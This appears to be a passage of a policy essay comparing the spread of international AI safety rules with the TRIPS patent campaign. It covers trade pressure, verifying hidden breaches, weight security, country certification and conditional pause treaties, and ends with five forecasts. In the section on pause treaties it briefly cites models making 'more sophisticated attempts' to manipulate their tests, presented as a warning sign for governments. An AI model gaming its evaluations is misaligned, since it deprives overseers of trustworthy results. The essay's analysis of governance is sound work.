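No government now pushes for AI safety rules abroad the way the United States once pushed for patent protection. Trump opposes global regulation. The EU has strict rules for frontier models, but they apply mostly to American companies, and Trump has already threatened tariffs over other European technology rules. China calls for cooperation on safety but doesn't ask other countries to adopt any particular requirement.

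This could change quickly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they made this agreement at their September 2026 meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November to establish minimum guardrails, though this doesn't commit either country to a particular one. If the guardrails became duties to test models, two powerful states would want the same rule. Patent harmonization had less support than that in early 1986, when Europe and Japan still needed persuading.

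Industry support for AI safety rules is also weaker than it was for patents. Pfizer gained each time another country began to patent medicines, regardless of what other countries did. An AI developer pays for its own safety tests, and a foreign safety law helps its business only if the law also binds its competitors.

Even so, some developers have asked for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and acknowledges that its support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the companies they govern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out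 that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Karpf's suspicion is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but not a reason to expect the lobbying to fail. Pfizer was also pursuing its own profits, which is why it kept lobbying for more than a decade. The more serious doubt is whether AI companies will stay interested. Pfizer wanted Indian drug patents whatever its rank among drug companies, but an AI developer's interest may depend on its rank. A developer in first place may gain from a rule that slows everyone, while one in fourth place would rather catch up before such a rule takes effect.

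Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of commitment than essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. If Anthropic kept to such steps after losing its lead, its support would look more like Pfizer's.

### Bargains and sanctions

Governments already discuss AI alongside subjects on which they could trade concessions. BigGo Finance reports that the Shenzhen talks also covered about $60 billion of tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods. Ministers in the Uruguay Round likewise had patents and agriculture on the same agenda. But there is no sign that either president linked these issues by making a tariff cut depend on a safety rule.

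Governments that wanted an AI safety rule could create sanctions for it at the same time, so the current lack of a forum with sanctions is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The GATT could not reliably punish anyone in 1986, and negotiators fixed that in the same package that contained TRIPS. But governments would now have a weaker organization to build on, since the WTO's appeals body has not worked since 2019.

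### Who would notice a breach?

A drug company can buy a suspected copy in a pharmacy, test it and sue for patent infringement. But if an AI developer doesn't test whether its model can help people make biological weapons, the model it sells looks the same as if it had been tested. No competitor loses a sale because of the missing test, and the public may learn of it only after an attack, if at all.

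Outside experts can see more, but usually on the developer's terms. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That commercial concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the inspectors worked for a foreign government.

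Arms control is a closer precedent than patent law for rules that can be broken in secret. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) and concluded that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposed method of verification for the convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

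The same cases show that people inside a programme can partly replace the private parties who watch for violations in the patent system. Inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work after an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. AI companies employ many people who worry about safety, and some of them might report a breach if the law protected them.

Another way to create watchers would be to give someone a financial stake in whether developers follow the rules. If victims of a cyberattack could sue a developer that had skipped a required test, their lawyers would have a reason to look for the omission, and an insurer would have a reason to check for it before selling the developer a policy. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

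### When one country stays out

The sponsors of TRIPS still made money when countries only partly complied. If nine of ten equal markets granted a patent, the owner collected nine-tenths of the possible royalties. Even slow enforcement by courts could bring in some money.

Safety rules may not work this way. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". This is the weakest-link problem, but whether it applies to a particular risk depends on how the harm happens.

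Suppose ten countries each have one AI developer. Without safety rules, each developer has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident, and the rules cut this to 1 percent. The accidents are independent. All ten countries also store copies of the same model, and a thief makes one attempt a year to steal it from whichever country guards it least. The attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time against an unprotected copy and 1 percent of the time against a protected one. These figures are invented.

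| Countries that comply | Patent royalties | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that the thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 65.1% | 10% |
| Nine | $90 million | 17.8% | 10% |
| All ten | $100 million | 9.6% | 1% |

If nine of ten countries adopt the rules, they achieve about 85 percent of the reduction in accidents that all ten could achieve, which is close to the patent result. They don't reduce theft at all, because thieves go to the tenth country. A coalition of willing governments can therefore prevent many of the accidents careless developers cause, but rules on securing model weights have to cover every place that holds a copy.

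That may be fewer places than the phrase "worst governed country" suggests. A country with no advanced chips and no copies of a closed model can't leak that model's weights. Abungu and colleagues argue that India, Singapore and some other countries usually left out of the discussion could matter because they may host large data centres, or because developers there could modify powerful open-weight models. But once a developer has published a model's weights, every country with enough computing power becomes a possible weak link, and no rule on data centres can recall the copies.

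### Which countries would give way?

The patent campaign's formula for trade pressure also fits AI. A government accepts a rule when the loss it expects to avoid, (p − q) × L, plus any benefits on offer, B, exceeds the rule's net cost, C.

Suppose the rule requires governments to ensure that frontier models are tested before release and that their weights are protected. The table applies this rule to a middle power that imports all its advanced chips, to the United States and to China. The figures, in billions of dollars a year, are again invented.

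| | Middle power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Losing American chips | Losing some European trade and Chinese minerals | Tighter limits on American chips |
| Loss if it happens (L) | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Chance after refusing (p) | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance after complying (q) | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Benefits offered (B) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Net cost of the rule (C) | 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
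| Result | 2.8 > 0.5, so it accepts | 5.5 < 20, so it refuses | 2 < 15, so it refuses |

The middle power accepts because it needs the chips and has few developers to restrain. The conditions the United States attached to chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fit this case, although they covered security rather than tests for dangerous abilities. A second supplier would weaken the pressure. If Huawei could replace most of the lost chips, L might fall from 5 to 0.3, and the sum would be 0.45, slightly too little for the middle power to accept.

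China refuses for a different reason. American chip limits are meant to hold it back, so Chinese officials can expect the limits to continue however carefully Chinese companies test their models. A harsher threat would hardly help, but a believable promise to relax the limits would do more. Cutting q to 20 percent would raise the expected loss avoided from 2 to 14, which almost covers the cost. However, China might not believe the promise, because many American officials would object to selling computing power to a rival.

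China can also answer American pressure with threats that South Korea could not make in 1985. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip limits. China had also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, but only until late November.

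Most of C for the two leading countries comes from fear of falling behind. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Suppose testing and security cost each country 2, and the rest of C is what it would lose if it held back while the other raced ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of that loss to 10 percent, C would fall to 3.8 for the United States and 3.3 for China. The United States would then accept under the same outside pressure as before, and a modest tariff cut could cover China's remaining shortfall of 1.3.

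Europe and Japan are a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China than Korea is. Their own companies, rather than American threats, persuaded them to support patent rules in the GATT. By analogy, a middle power may accept AI rules to buy chips, but the United States and China will probably accept them only if each comes to want them. The formula can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it assigns a value to national security, which governments often refuse to do.

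### Can negotiators keep up?

The Uruguay Round took seven years and seven months, and India then waited until 2005 to grant drug patents. AI changes much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They found that the time horizon on mainly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

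If the trend continued, the time horizon would double about 6.7 times in two years. It would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to roughly 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work. Over the length of the Uruguay Round, it would grow more than 30 million times. This is not a forecast, but it shows why a negotiation as long as the one that produced TRIPS could not rely on a description of the models that existed when it began.

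The trend has held up well so far. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would mean between six and seven and a half doublings in two years. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test this. A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since developers may also improve their safeguards.

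Patent negotiators could set a 20-year patent term in a treaty and leave it unchanged, but a fixed computing threshold in an AI treaty would soon cover the wrong models as training methods improved. Governments would do better to agree on who may change the threshold and how often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for a yearly review and another for changes as often as every couple of months.

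Talks can take much less time than the seven years of the Uruguay Round. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in 1944. They add that talks usually take longer when groups of countries have divergent interests, as in the Uruguay Round and AI. A serious accident might bring those interests together. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, and therefore want companies to report incidents so that smaller failures can build support for rules before a large one does.

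### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whether each country enforces them. Certified countries would ban imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In one version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

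Suppose France and Japan are certified and a third country, which requires no safety tests, is not. A company there trains a model and uses it to design an engine. France must bar imports of the engine. If Japan buys the engine to please its carmakers, it could lose its own certificate and its sales to France. Governments often fail to punish a trading partner because each hopes that another will do it, but this punishment would be automatic, and stopping it would take political effort.

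Under one version of the standards, a country would require licences for developing and deploying models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect companies, so the international body would not need to see developers' secrets. A country without a capable regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies instead.

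TRIPS handles hidden breaches similarly by letting courts make a rival prove that it did not use a patented process. Certification would also shift the burden of proof, since a country would have to show that its oversight worked before it could trade freely. But AI would be much harder to trace through a supply chain, because customs officers can't tell from an engine, for example, which model helped to design it.

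Aviation is a better precedent than patents in that it concerns safety. Trager and colleagues describe how American officials check whether other countries meet international aviation standards and can bar airlines from countries that don't. This works well because a foreign airline has to land its planes in the United States to serve passengers there. A ban on AI services would be harder to enforce because customers can reach a foreign model over the internet.

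Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. As with TRIPS, adopting rules does not prove that they worked, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

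A study of treaties offers more general support, finding that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This may partly reflect selection, since governments are probably more willing to accept trade penalties for breaking rules they already expect to follow.

The proposal's main weakness is that it needs large markets to join first. If only small countries banned uncertified AI, developers could ignore them. Trager and colleagues also warn that if one key state left, a series of others might follow. This was less of a danger for TRIPS because leaving it meant leaving the WTO and losing trade rights unrelated to patents.

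### Making a pause depend on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would test every model above a computing threshold during development. Governments would have to make a developer pause only if the institutes decided that its model posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it could be effective only if the United States and China both joined.

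Governments could check compliance by tracking chip sales, watching for large data centres by satellite and carrying out inspections. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used. These measures would detect hidden breaches better than certification alone, because chips and data centres are easier to observe than a developer's internal tests.

The decision to pause would be much harder to settle. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe, and they accept that small changes in a test's wording can alter its result. When the first joint exercise found the same problem, nothing depended on the outcome. Under this treaty, a disputed result could cost a company billions of dollars, giving its government a strong reason to question the method.

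Wagman, who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, suggests watching for other warning signs, including a rapid increase in AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in the use of chips. Governments would agree beforehand which steps to slow when the signs appeared. They would then not have to negotiate this during an emergency, although they would still have to agree that a sign had appeared.

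Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining. Judging by the patent record, these incentives would probably bring in middle powers, but they would do little to bring in the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most. The treaty therefore depends more on mutual restraint between those two countries than on trade.

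### Legitimacy, evasion and retaliation

Many governments would see trade-backed AI rules as a repeat of TRIPS, in which rich countries write the standards and poorer ones accept them to keep their exports. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), prepared by a mainly Chinese group of experts, calls for a system centred on the UN. It describes export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation. Trager and colleagues concede that a small club of countries would have less legitimacy, so other states might comply less.

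They suggest reserving places on the governing board for countries without frontier developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and elects the rest. Seats alone might not be enough. TRIPS lost support when governments found that it made medicines expensive, and Abungu and colleagues expect the stories developing countries tell about AI to matter in a similar way. If those governments came to believe that safety rules would keep them from technology their economies needed to grow, they would resist the rules wherever the negotiations took place. Early access to useful models would do more than board votes to convince them otherwise.

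Companies might also move to escape the rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. This would make the weakest-link problem worse, since the riskiest projects would gather in the least careful country. But a developer that moves still needs customers, thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. If the main markets accepted only models with auditable records of their training and testing, as the article proposes, a company would gain little by moving. This argument applies to companies that want to sell openly, but not to criminals or to a government that wants a model for its own use.

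The risk of retaliation is the hardest of the three to address. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or national security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A country that thought the safety argument was an excuse could retaliate anyway, as the United States threatened to do over European digital rules. Governments could reduce the risk by attaching conditions to new benefits instead of withdrawing existing ones. A country that has never had a right to buy a particular chip has less reason to object to conditions on the sale, as was the case with the American trade preferences of the 1980s.

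### Five predictions

These predictions combine the patent record with the evidence on AI. The percentages are rough judgements, and no model produced them.

By the end of 2028, no treaty in force will require both the United States and China to have frontier models tested before release (90 percent confidence). Neither country is easy to coerce, neither has made such a rule a condition of trade, and the Council of Europe's much weaker convention had no ratifications a year after it opened. The best reason to doubt this prediction is the speed of events in 2026, when the two presidents moved from a safety channel to talk of guardrails in two months. They have more chances soon. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January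 2027. A serious accident could speed things up further.

By the end of 2028, at least one middle power will have passed a binding rule on the security of data centres or model weights in order to buy American chips (65 percent likely). This follows from the linkage condition and the security terms in the Gulf chip deals, and it resembles South Korea's quick settlement in 1986. However, the United States withdrew a general rule of this kind in 2025 to avoid burdening its own companies, and it may put chip sales ahead of security abroad, especially if Huawei becomes a serious competitor.

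If Congress requires safety tests for frontier models, the United States will ask at least one trading partner for similar tests within two years of the law taking effect (60 percent). The law would impose a cost on American developers that their foreign competitors might avoid, giving them the same reason to complain to trade officials that Pfizer had. But a domestic law may not be enough without a well-organized industry behind it. The United States had examined patents since 1836 but did not tie them to trade in this way until the 1980s. The prediction will be wrong if those two years pass without any such request in a trade agreement, negotiation or Section 301 case.

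Countries will adopt similar reporting requirements for AI developers before they agree on which test results are acceptable. There is a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, at least two more countries outside the EU will require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but no two of the EU, the United States and China will have written the same pass mark for a dangerous ability into law. Countries agreed on patent procedures in 1970 and 2000 but never on a common test for an inventive step, and New York copied California's framework but kept its own deadline. However, engineers might agree on a common test faster than patent lawyers could, particularly if the leading developers already use it.

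If the United States and China sign a binding agreement on AI safety, there is a 70 percent chance that its main duties will concern things each country can check without examining the other's models, such as large data centres, chip purchases or warnings about incidents. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia relied on satellites and inspections, and patent rules spread partly because anyone could read a statute or buy a copied pill. But governments sometimes accept promises they can't verify, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention and as Trump and Xi did in their political understanding on military AI. This prediction would be wrong if the agreement's main duties governed how companies train or test models, with no inspections or other outside checks.
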